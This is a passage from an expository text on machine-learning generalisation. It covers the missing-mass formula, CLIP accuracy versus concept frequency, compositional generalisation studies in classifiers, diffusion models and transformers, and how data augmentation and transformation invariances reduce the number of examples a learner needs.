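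$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

where $U_n$ is the total probability of the kinds not yet seen. Statisticians call it the missing mass. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives the same formula as the expected error of a very simple learner, which stores every labelled input, recalls the label if the input comes up again, and fails on anything new.

For example, suppose there are a million rare situations, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Together they make up 1% of all cases. After 10 million examples, ten times the number of rare situations, the share of new cases that are of kinds missing from the training data will have fallen only from 1% to about 0.90%. After 100 million examples, it will be about 0.37%.

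Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give bounds that hold for any set of probabilities. With $N$ kinds and $n$ samples, the expected missing mass is at most $e^{-n/N}$ when $n \le N$, and at most $N/(en)$ when $n > N$. For ten billion combinations and ten billion photographs, the bound is 37%, which is reached when all combinations are equally likely. For the same number of combinations and a collection the size of LAION-400M, the bound is 96%. If the number of kinds is infinite, no such bound exists, because for any rate of decline, some distribution has a missing mass that declines more slowly.

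In the example with a million rare situations, the missing mass drops sharply after about a billion examples because all those situations are equally likely. Real frequencies usually vary much more. Words in text, for instance, roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha > 0$. Hutter shows that the missing mass then falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, halving the missing mass takes four times as much data. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, so that rare kinds hold more of the total probability, it takes 2,048 times as much.

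Developers don't know these probabilities, but they can estimate the missing mass from the training data. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of examples that are the only ones of their kind, divided by $n$. In the example with 10 million draws, about 90,500 of the rare situations would have occurred exactly once, which gives the correct answer of 0.90%. The estimate can fail when probabilities fall off quickly, and *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. Developers also have to decide which photographs count as the same kind before they can use the estimate.

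### When rare situations become common

A missing mass of 0.37% sounds harmless, but it applies only to new inputs from the training distribution. If kind $i$ has probability $q_i$ at a new site, the expected share of unseen kinds there is

$$\sum_i q_i (1-p_i)^n$$

If the million rare situations make up 30% of cases at the new site instead of 1%, and each is still as likely as the others, then cases of a kind missing from the dataset are thirty times more common there.

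| Training examples | Unseen kinds at the old sites | Unseen kinds at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.90% | 27% |
| 100 million | 0.37% | 11% |
| 1 billion | 0.00005% | 0.001% |

The Good-Turing estimate would not reveal this, since it depends only on the training data. The frequency of an input also doesn't measure how serious a mistake on it would be. Yuille and Liu note, for example, that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

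These calculations treat each kind of input as either seen or unseen. A single example is rarely enough to learn from, so the number of examples of each kind (density) also matters.

### Frequency and accuracy in models trained on web images

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often that concept occurs in its training data. Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, which can classify a photograph without training on the particular task. It compares the photograph with the name of each candidate class and chooses the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, although the training data may well contain examples of those classes.

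They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using class names and the nouns in captions and prompts. For each concept, they searched the training captions for the words and ran an automatic tagging model over the training images. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in both its caption and its image, because the two often don't match. In YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 36% of the images had no concept in common with their captions. They repeated the count for five training sets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million images, and compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

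For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count. If $f$ is the number of training examples of a concept, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

so each tenfold increase in examples adds about $b$ percentage points. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training sets.

| Training set | No examples found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
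|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

This is what "exponential" means in the title: to keep gaining accuracy at a steady rate, a developer has to keep multiplying the data.

One possible explanation is that common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test images in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues checked this with a model whose developers had started with 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to test images. Its accuracy was much lower, but the logarithmic relation remained. The relation also held for models trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions. Near-copies therefore can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is still a correlation, because nobody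 varied the number of examples of a concept while keeping everything else the same, and common things may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

The evidence for image generators is weaker. Aesthetic scores rose with frequency, but existing human ratings showed no consistent trend. Udandarao and colleagues then asked six volunteers to judge generated portraits of public figures, and their judgements did follow the logarithmic pattern.

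Concepts with no training examples are the most relevant to unseen distributions, but their results are the hardest to interpret. With the three smaller training sets, accuracy was clearly lowest for these concepts. With LAION-400M, it was about the same as for concepts with one to ten examples, and two other models trained on that set did slightly better on the concepts with none. Some of these concepts probably did appear in the training data, because the researchers set the tagging model to a strict threshold, which avoids false matches but misses some real ones. They left these concepts out of their main plots because the counts were noisy. The models may also have recognised some new concepts from their resemblance to familiar ones. The counts aren't enough to tell how much each explanation contributes, so the 51.8% isn't good evidence either that CLIP can handle unseen concepts or that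 it can't.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. The same concepts tended to be rare in each set, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the sets' concept frequencies, even though their creators had collected and filtered them differently. To test the effect of this rarity, Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 photographs spread evenly over 290 of the rarest concepts, which is in effect a shift that makes rare situations common. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because many of the concepts are similar-looking birds and aircraft that would be hard to tell apart anyway.

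### Later evidence on frequency

Two CLIP models trained on LAION-400M also generally did better on groups of concepts that appeared more often in the captions, according to *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025). The training data for more recent models usually isn't public, so researchers have to use substitutes. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that the frequency of emotion words in Google Books correlated with how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised each emotion. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL 32B was 42 to 47 percentage points less accurate on counterfactual arrangements of objects than on real ones, but the gap may reflect the model's learned priors about particular objects as well as the rarity of the arrangements.

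Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, give a reason not to treat the logarithmic relation as a fixed law. On the classes of ImageNet, they found that CLIP's accuracy depended less on class frequency than that of ordinary supervised classifiers, and that the link weakened as the training set grew. Part of the reason is that a supervised classifier always has to choose among all 1,000 classes, while CLIP only has to match the images and captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 examples from their dataset contains about 600 classes, so a rare class competes with fewer common ones. When Wen and colleagues gave a supervised classifier a random subset of the classes at each training step, its predictions also became less biased towards common classes. So the number of examples a rare concept needs depends partly on how the model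 is trained.

### Learning without seeing every combination

A learner like Hutter's knows nothing about any input it hasn't stored, so it can't cope with ten billion combinations. A learner that could work out what each value contributes, and how the contributions combine, might need to see only the 100 values and a small fraction of the combinations. Yuille and Liu expected compositional models of this kind to be part of the solution, but doubted that the neural networks of 2018 could generalise in this way.

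It is unclear whether trained models can infer combinations they haven't seen, and the early evidence from CLIP is mixed. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the frequencies of individual objects predicted how well CLIP matched images and captions, even when those objects had never occurred together in training. However, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports lower accuracy on concepts that occurred together less often than their separate frequencies would predict.

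## Can a model recombine what it has seen?

A neural network first turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes its answer from that list. If each value of each factor made its own fixed contribution to the list, a network that had learned these contributions could handle combinations of values that never occurred in its training data. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

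### Adding up the parts

A representation is additive if the list of numbers (the vector) for a combination is the sum of one vector per value:

$$u(c_1, \dots, c_m) = u_1(c_1) + \dots + u_m(c_m)$$

Here $c_1$ might be the species, $c_2$ the background, and so on through all $m$ factors. With ten factors of ten values each, each coordinate (one position in the list) depends on 100 terms. Nine of these are redundant, because adding 5 to every species term and subtracting 5 from every term of any one of the other nine factors does not change any sum. That leaves 91 free terms per coordinate, compared with ten billion if every combination had its own number.

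In principle, the ecologists could find these terms with 91 photographs, one as a reference and 90 that each change one factor to one of its nine other values. To predict the vector for any combination, they would add the change that each new value makes to the reference vector. An eleventh factor would multiply the number of combinations by ten but require only nine more photographs.

*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same saving in terms of changes to an image. Suppose there are $|A_1|$ ways to change the scenery and $|A_2|$ ways to change the animal. If a learner can make the two kinds of change separately and in either order, it needs to learn at most $|A_1| + |A_2|$ changes instead of $|A_1| \times |A_2|$. For an ordered factor, such as the number of animals, it may need to learn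 only one change ("add an animal") and repeat it.

The saving depends on the strong assumption that a hare contributes the same thing to the representation whatever the background. Some hares turn white in winter. Photographs of brown hares in scrub and of coyotes in snow don't show this, so a prediction that adds "hare" to "snow" could be wrong.

A plain sum also can't represent how things are arranged. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. A possible solution is to combine each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding. McCoy and colleagues found that formulas of this kind closely approximate the representations in seven large language models. A formula fitted without any sentence that had "scientist"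 as its subject still worked for such sentences, which suggests that the models' representations are quite regular. However, the models' training data presumably included many such sentences, so this didn't test whether the models can combine words and roles that never appeared together in their training data.

### A four-by-four grid

Suppose the ecologists have four species and four backgrounds, and photographs of eight of the sixteen combinations. The table shows one coordinate of the representation for each combination, with a question mark where they have no photograph.

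| | Scrub | Snow | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 1 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Bobcat | ? | 5 | 8 | ? |
| Hare | ? | ? | 9 | 5 |
| Deer | 6 | ? | ? | 7 |

If the representation is additive, the ecologists can fill in the rest. Going from snow to sand adds 3 for the bobcat, so it must also add 3 for the coyote, which gives the coyote in sand a value of 6. Going from sand to grass subtracts 4 for the hare, so the coyote in grass has a value of 2. They can check this result with the deer, whose value rises by 1 from scrub to grass. Adding 1 to the coyote's value in scrub also gives 2. The check is possible because they have eight observations and the grid has only $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ free terms.

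*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If two factors have $n$ values each, and every value occurs in two training combinations in the same staggered pattern as in the table, then the $2n$ training combinations determine the representations of all $n^2$ combinations. With 100 values per factor, 200 of the 10,000 combinations are enough. The proof treats the $2n$ equations as independent, although one is redundant, as in the example. The result still holds because each sum still has only one possible value.

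Knowing the representations isn't enough to classify a photograph. In the example, a coyote in sand and a deer in scrub both have the value 6, so this coordinate alone can't distinguish them. The result therefore also assumes that the vectors for the values point in sufficiently independent directions. For the four-by-four grid, they must span seven dimensions, so that a photograph's vector splits into an animal part and a background part in exactly one way. Uselis and colleagues note that this condition can fail when there are too many values for the representation.

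The staggered pattern matters too. Suppose instead that the ecologists have photographed coyotes and bobcats only in scrub and snow, and hares and deer only on sand and grass, as could easily happen if they worked in two regions that shared no species or scenery. They still have eight combinations, and each species and each background still occurs in two of them.

| | Scrub | Snow | Sand | Grass |
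|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 1 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Bobcat | 3 | 5 | ? | ? |
| Hare | ? | ? | 9 | 5 |
| Deer | ? | ? | 11 | 7 |

This time the missing values could be almost anything. Adding 10 to the terms for hare and deer and subtracting 10 from the terms for sand and grass leaves all eight observed values the same, but it raises the prediction for a hare in scrub by 10 and lowers the prediction for a coyote in sand by 10. As in the example of the coyotes and lynxes, two different worlds fit the same training data, and more photographs of the same eight combinations would not distinguish between them. One photograph of a hare in scrub would be enough to fix the values of the other seven missing combinations.

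The training data can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each value and a line between two dots whenever the data contain that combination. For two factors, the data determine every cell of the grid if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through others. "Two combinations per value" is therefore enough only if those combinations connect all the dots.

### What image classifiers learn

The mathematical result assumes a representation that is already additive. Uselis and colleagues studied when an ordinary network learns one. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to name two properties of each image, such as a digit and its colour. They chose $n$ values for each property, showed the network each value in $k$ combinations, and tested it on the rest. They also used the test combinations to select the best version of the network, an advantage that developers don't have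 in practice.

With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the network trained on six of the nine combinations and was nearly 100% accurate on them. Its accuracy on the other three depended on which property it had to name. Accuracy fell by about 78 points for the digit in coloured digits, but by only 3 points for the orientation in a collection of abstract shapes. Every collection had at least one property for which the drop was fairly small.

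A fall of 78 points leaves the network below the 33% that guessing would achieve. The network probably uses colour to narrow down the digit. Each colour appears with two of the three digits in training and with the third in the test, so this would rule out the right answer every time.

More images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. When Uselis and colleagues gave the network four times as many, its accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on seen ones. This test is less informative than it sounds because it used $k = 1$, meaning that each shape had only one colour, like the red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts in the earlier toy example. The shape labels and the colour labels then divide the training images into the same groups, so nothing in the data shows which property each label refers to. But Uselis and colleagues also tested the network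 on photographs of real objects with $k = 2$, where the combinations do link up, and found that more images didn't help there either.

Training on more combinations did help. The table summarises how the network changed as the share of combinations in training increased. The middle column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's representations with examples of every combination, including those left out of the network's own training.

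| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy when the classifier sees every combination | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the representation contains the necessary information, but not in a form that carries over to new combinations. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate orange from blue using only circles. If the representation isn't additive, orange squares may end up on the blue side of the boundary. The classifier could learn a better boundary from examples of orange squares, but then the developer would have to collect every combination. Sums of separate vectors reproduced more than 80% of the variation in the representations only when training covered more than 75% of the combinations.

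In theory, with ten values per factor, 20% of the combinations would be enough for a learner with an additive representation, but in these experiments the network needed more than 75% before it learned such a representation. Replacing it with a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, didn't close this gap. When trained on 92% of the abstract-shape combinations, the transformer was 66.0% accurate on the rest, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50. Doubling its training images from 60,000 to 120,000 lowered its accuracy to 57.3%.

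Pretraining on large image collections helped more. Uselis and colleagues took the representations of CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, and estimated a vector for each value from two combinations, as in the staggered grid. In every dataset, the best model was more than 90% accurate on at least one property. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but neither was close to perfect on everything. When they trained a small network on the representations of a large DINO model, its accuracy on the abstract shapes rose from 70% after training on a quarter of the combinations to 95% after training on 93% of them. Pretrained models therefore seem partly additive, and they still benefit from seeing more combinations.

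### Coverage and density in image generators

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of images fixed to separate the effects of coverage and density (the number of examples of each combination). They trained diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise from random pixels, on simple computer-drawn images. They gave each model the values to draw, such as a colour and a shape. A program then checked whether the picture had those values, so the results didn't depend on human judgement.

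The main comparison used four shapes and eight colours, which makes 32 combinations. Each model trained on 8, 16 or 24 of these, with a total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. The number of images per combination therefore ranged from 208 (24 combinations, 5,000 images) to 1,875 (8 combinations, 15,000 images). At each total, accuracy on the combinations left out of training rose with the number of combinations in training, even though each had fewer images. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. With 10,000 images and 24 combinations, the models drew the right shape in the right colour for all eight missing combinations.

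A follow-up used up to eight shapes and sixteen colours, with the total held at about 15,000 images. Accuracy was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

The grid example helps explain why the lowest coverage was so difficult. Eight combinations that must include all eight colours can include each colour only once, so no two shapes shared a colour and nothing connected one shape's cells to another's. But a model that picked shapes and colours at random would produce the right pair only about 3% of the time, so 40% suggests some recombination even here. Real images contain regularities that the bare grid lacks, such as a square keeping its outline when its colour changes.

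Sethi and colleagues also tried other pairs of properties. For each pair, the table gives the percentage accuracy on the property that was harder for the models, except for shape and count, where it gives both.

| Pair | Property | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
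| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |

These runs are weaker evidence that coverage matters more than density, because the number of images and the length of training both rose with coverage. They do show that the benefit isn't limited to colours and shapes.

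Shape and count was the only pair for which neither property improved. Most of the failed pictures contained objects that touched and merged into one, which the scoring program counted as the wrong shape. The test also had little room to vary coverage. Four shapes and three counts gave only twelve combinations, and Sethi and colleagues added some to the training sets so that every value appeared. As a result, the models at "25%" trained on six combinations and those at "50%" on seven. The result shows that recombination can fail even when a model has seen most of the combinations, but it is weak evidence of what more coverage would do for this pair on a larger grid.

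### Values outside the training range

Even perfect recombination would only cover values that occur in training. To test other values, Sethi and colleagues trained models on one property at a time. One model learned to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. It was 96.8% accurate on sizes between the training values, such as 12.5 pixels, but only 51.5% accurate on radii of 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels. It could draw circles up to about 4 pixels larger or 2 pixels smaller than any it had seen. Models trained on other ranges could also draw circles somewhat beyond those ranges, so the limits weren't due to particular sizes being hard to draw.

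The results for position were similar. A model that had learned to place circles within 18 pixels of the centre, horizontally and vertically, was right 49% of the time when the requested position was 4.6 pixels outside that square, and 11% of the time when it was 5.8 pixels outside. Sometimes it drew several circles or placed the circle closer to the centre than requested.

Sethi and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps, made little difference to accuracy on a somewhat easier set of values outside the range.

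| Property | 10,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 77.6% | 80.4% |
| Position | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| Rotation | 81.2% | 64.2% |
| Count | 14.6% | 13.3% |

All of these changes are within the variation between repeated runs. The result for count is hard to interpret because, in this version of the test, the basic model drew the right number of objects only 54.7% of the time even for counts it had trained on.

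Changing the network had larger effects on accuracy, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The standard model was a transformer with 22 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). Sethi and colleagues compared it with a much larger transformer and with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again. The table gives the models' accuracy outside the training range.

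| Network | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 22 million parameters | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Transformer, 306 million parameters | 44.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |
| U-Net, 22 million parameters | 21.2% | 11.2% | 79.6% |

The U-Net's score on rotation is what a model would get by always using the nearest angle from training. Its advantage on count is less certain than the averages make it look, because the small transformer's three runs differed widely and one of them failed on every new count except zero. On rotation, ten runs of the small transformer with the same training images scored between 32% and 100%. All ten were perfect inside the training range, so ordinary test data would not have shown which of them could extrapolate.

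How a model receives its instructions also matters. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the numerical radius with an encoded sentence stating it, accuracy on sizes between the training values fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. The number 12.5 lies between 12 and 13, but the encoded sentences don't seem to preserve that order in a way the model could use.

An unfamiliar value of one property can also lower a model's accuracy on others. In a model that had learned size, position, shape and colour together, requesting a position outside the training range lowered accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, even though the shapes were familiar, so the properties did not simply add up. Accuracy on colour stayed at 100%, and an unfamiliar size didn't affect any of the other properties.

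Sethi and colleagues caution that their images are synthetic. They also tried eight existing text-to-image models, whose training data they didn't control. The best model drew the right number of circles 58% of the time. None reliably followed a requested size. When the requested size grew by 10% of the picture's width, the circle grew by less than 1% on average.

### Evidence from CLIP

The experiments so far used small grids and artificial or carefully staged images. Web collections contain far more concepts, but many combinations of them are missing. Uselis and colleagues tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and found that most of the cells were empty. Plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never appear in the training set.

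CLIP seems to handle some of these gaps. Wiedemer and colleagues searched two standard collections of captioned photographs for examples whose objects had never all appeared together in CLIP's training data. In one test, the model received a caption and had to rank the matching photograph in its top ten. Depending on the training set, 17% to 44% of the examples were new combinations, and CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar ones. In the reverse test, where it had to find the caption for a photograph, it did slightly worse on the new combinations.

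Wiedemer and colleagues could predict CLIP's success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. If one object occurs in 10,000 training examples and another in 100, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 100} = 1{,}000$, the same as for two objects that occur in 1,000 examples each. A rare object therefore lowers the predicted success even if the other is very common. They conclude that CLIP learns objects separately from the things they usually appear with, and that balancing how often each object occurs would help it generalise.

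This is good evidence of recombination in a model trained on real data, but the task is a fairly easy form of recombination. A search engine could find a picture of a dog and a kite by taking pictures with dogs and keeping those that also contain kites, without identifying which object was red or which was above the other. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only objects, and they expect captions to be less predictable when they assign different attributes to several objects.

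Some of the combinations may also have been less new than they seem. A photograph with three objects counts as new if the three never occurred together, even if every pair of them did. Captions often leave out background objects, and the search of the training data missed any object that the caption didn't mention, so some of the "new" combinations may have appeared many times in CLIP's training images.

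### When a new sequence isn't a new task

A related problem affects tests of language models and other transformers. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the result of applying several functions to a string of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. They tested the models on familiar functions in new sequences. Some models, which they call direct models, learned only from the final results, while others also learned from the intermediate results.

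With six ordinary string functions, the direct models could do very well on new sequences. Pruthi and colleagues then tried six functions that each replace every letter using a random one-to-one table. The direct models got 0% of the new sequences right, even when a sequence had only two functions. The models that learned from intermediate results were nearly perfect in both cases.

The difference arises because ordinary functions often give the same result when applied in a different order. Sorting a string and then finding its most common letter gives the same result as finding the letter and then sorting, because sorting a single letter does nothing. A model that has learned one of these sequences can give the right answer for the other without combining anything. Random tables almost never give the same result in both orders. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing,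 which can go anywhere in a sequence without changing the result, the direct models became nearly perfect on new sequences of random tables too.

To measure the effect, one study grouped sequences of six string functions by what each sequence does and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
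|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

They applied a strict rule, counting two sequences as equivalent if both gave the same result for as few as 1% of inputs. Under a looser rule that required agreement on 95% of inputs, the models scored 84% on a test that supposedly had no equivalents in training. Partial overlap between training and test sequences is therefore enough to inflate a score.

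The 0% on random tables is remarkable because the training data usually contain enough information to work out the answer. Suppose the new sequence is "A, then D", and the model has trained on "A, then C", "B, then C" and "B, then D". Because the tables are one-to-one, one can undo any sequence. Applying "A, then C", undoing "B, then C" and applying "B, then D" has the same effect as "A, then D". This is the same reasoning as in the four-by-four grid, with undoing in place of subtraction. The direct models learned the training sequences perfectly but didn't learn this structure.

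Accuracy also depends on where each function, or module, appears. Pruthi and colleagues measure how much this changes between training and test by

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{test}}(T_j) \,\|\, P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\right)$$

where $k$ is the length of the sequence, $P(T_j)$ is how often each function occurs in position $j$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if every function is equally common in each position in both sets. It becomes large if, for example, sorting usually comes first in training and last in the test. As it increased, accuracy fell steadily, both for direct models and for those that learned from intermediate results. The intermediate results help a model to learn what each function does, but apparently not to use it equally well in every position.

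The pattern may extend to larger models. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on a program rose substantially if the training data included a different program with the same purpose, and only a little otherwise. The researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since they couldn't control the structure of these programs as they could with their own functions.

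### Why the results differ

Uselis and colleagues found that more data didn't lead to compositional generalisation, but a 2025 paper by Redhardt, Akram and Schug is titled *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*. They can both be right, because "more data" may mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. Pruthi and colleagues list the 2025 paper among studies that place conditions on the training data, in this case "connected support". Such conditions generally require every component to occur in training, in sufficiently varied combinations. Connected support appears to correspond to the links in the four-by-four grid. More data from disconnected blocks would not meet this condition, however large the model.

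Larger training sets usually contain more combinations as well as more examples. Wiedemer and colleagues found that the share of new combinations in their tests generally fell as the training set grew. A developer who sees accuracy improve with more training data therefore can't tell whether the model has become better at recombining or the test contains a smaller share of new combinations.

The size of the possible saving is also uncertain. In the controlled experiments, networks needed to see about 75% of the combinations of two properties. If the same share for every pair of factors were enough with ten factors, the requirement would be modest. With ten values per factor and all combinations equally likely, about 140 random photographs would include 75% of the 4,500 pairs of values, though a network would need many examples of each. If networks needed 75% of the full ten-factor combinations,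 they would need billions of photographs. None of these studies tested ten factors at once, and Uselis and colleagues expect that more factors would make the problem harder.

Which photograph the ecologists add next matters more than these totals. If they have thousands of pictures of coyotes in scrub and none of coyotes in snow, a picture of a coyote in snow adds a new combination and may link two parts of the grid that had nothing in common, while another in scrub only adds an example of a combination they already have. If hares change colour in winter, though, the ecologists will still need photographs of hares in snow.

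## What does data augmentation cover?

If the ecologists have no photograph of a coyote in snow, they could cut a coyote out of a picture taken in scrub and paste it onto a snowy background. Augmentation can fill gaps in the training data without more fieldwork, but only if the ecologists know about the gaps and can fill them from the photographs they have.

Formally, the developer chooses a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations, each of which turns one input into another, and a way of picking among them at random. ERM then minimises the average loss over transformed copies of the training examples:

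$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\ell(f(T(x_i)), y_i)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}$ is the average over the random choice of transformation. In practice, the training program usually picks a new transformation each time it loads a photograph, so over 100 passes through the data, the model may be trained on 100 versions of each photograph.

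The transformation changes $x_i$ but keeps the label $y_i$. The formula therefore assumes that $T(x_i)$ always has the same correct label as $x_i$. The training data can't confirm this, because nobody has labelled the transformed pictures separately.

### When a transformation changes the label

A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, and a developer trains a digit classifier, turning each image upside down half of the time. Half of the training images that look like a 6 will then have the label 6, and the other half, which started as 9s, will have the label 9. The classifier has no basis for choosing between the two labels. If it guesses, it will get about half of all 6s and 9s wrong, or 10% of all digits.

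The same rotation does little harm to a 0 or an 8, and a small rotation is safe even for a 6. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, rotated images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by at most 10 degrees and shifted them by at most a tenth of the image size. They left out the mirroring they used on their other datasets. When they added one such copy for each real image, accuracy rose from 99.58% to 99.67% for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and from 99.17% to 99.55% for ConvNeXt-V2, a newer one.

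Whether a transformation is safe depends on the task as well as the images. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a random change of colour, which leaves the labels of many objects intact but can turn a red traffic light green. A random crop can also remove the part of the picture that determines the label. The developer therefore needs some knowledge of the target domain to choose the transformations. Ecologists can safely recolour photographs when training a model to tell coyotes from hares, but perhaps not when training it to tell apart two birds that differ mainly in plumage.

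An augmented picture can be correctly labelled but unrealistic. A brown hare pasted onto snow is still a hare, but it may look nothing like the white hares in the real winter pictures that the classifier will be used on.

Augmentation also can't determine whether the large animals in the snow are coyotes or lynxes. If a classifier receives only the animal's size, the background and the time of day, changing "scrub" to "snow" in the coyote examples assumes that the large animals in the snow are coyotes. If they are lynxes, the new examples are wrong, and a test on held-out examples augmented in the same way would miss the mistake.

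### What a known invariance is worth

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, examine how much augmentation reduces the number of examples a learner needs when the transformations preserve the label. They mostly assume that the transformations form a group. This means that for each transformation, the set contains a transformation that undoes it, and that applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single member of the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. An input's orbit is all the versions of it that the group can produce, so the orbit of a photograph under these rotations is the photograph at four angles.

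A classifier that has to label 100 objects, each at any of 36 angles, must handle 3,600 pictures. A flexible class of rules could label these pictures in any way, so without information that the angle is irrelevant, a learner may have to see most of them. With augmentation, one labelled picture of each object is enough to give the labels for its other 35 angles. Some architectures build in this kind of symmetry, but augmentation is easier to apply to a new task.

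Learning theory measures the flexibility of a class of rules $H$ by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to it. Shao and colleagues define two variants for a group $G$, with

$$\text{VC}_o(H, G) \le \text{VC}_{ao}(H, G) \le \text{VC}(H)$$

The middle quantity counts only inputs from different orbits. The smallest also excludes any rule that gives different labels to two versions of one of these inputs. In the example with 100 objects, the ordinary VC dimension is 3,600 and both variants are 100.

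If some rule in the class correctly labels all the natural inputs and their transformed versions, the number of examples needed with augmentation depends on $\text{VC}_{ao}$. A learner that doesn't use the group may need a number proportional to the full VC dimension. Augmentation therefore helps, but it isn't the best use of the invariance, because the number of examples the best learner needs depends on $\text{VC}_o$, which can be much smaller than $\text{VC}_{ao}$.

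Shao and colleagues explain the gap with an example, shown here with the numbers from −100 to 100, excluding zero. Each candidate rule labels exactly 50 of the positive numbers "yes" and every other number "no". The learner knows that changing the sign of any number it will meet doesn't change the label. Since every rule labels all negative numbers "no", the correct label for any number it meets must be "no". A learner that applied the invariance to each new number would make no mistakes, even without training data.

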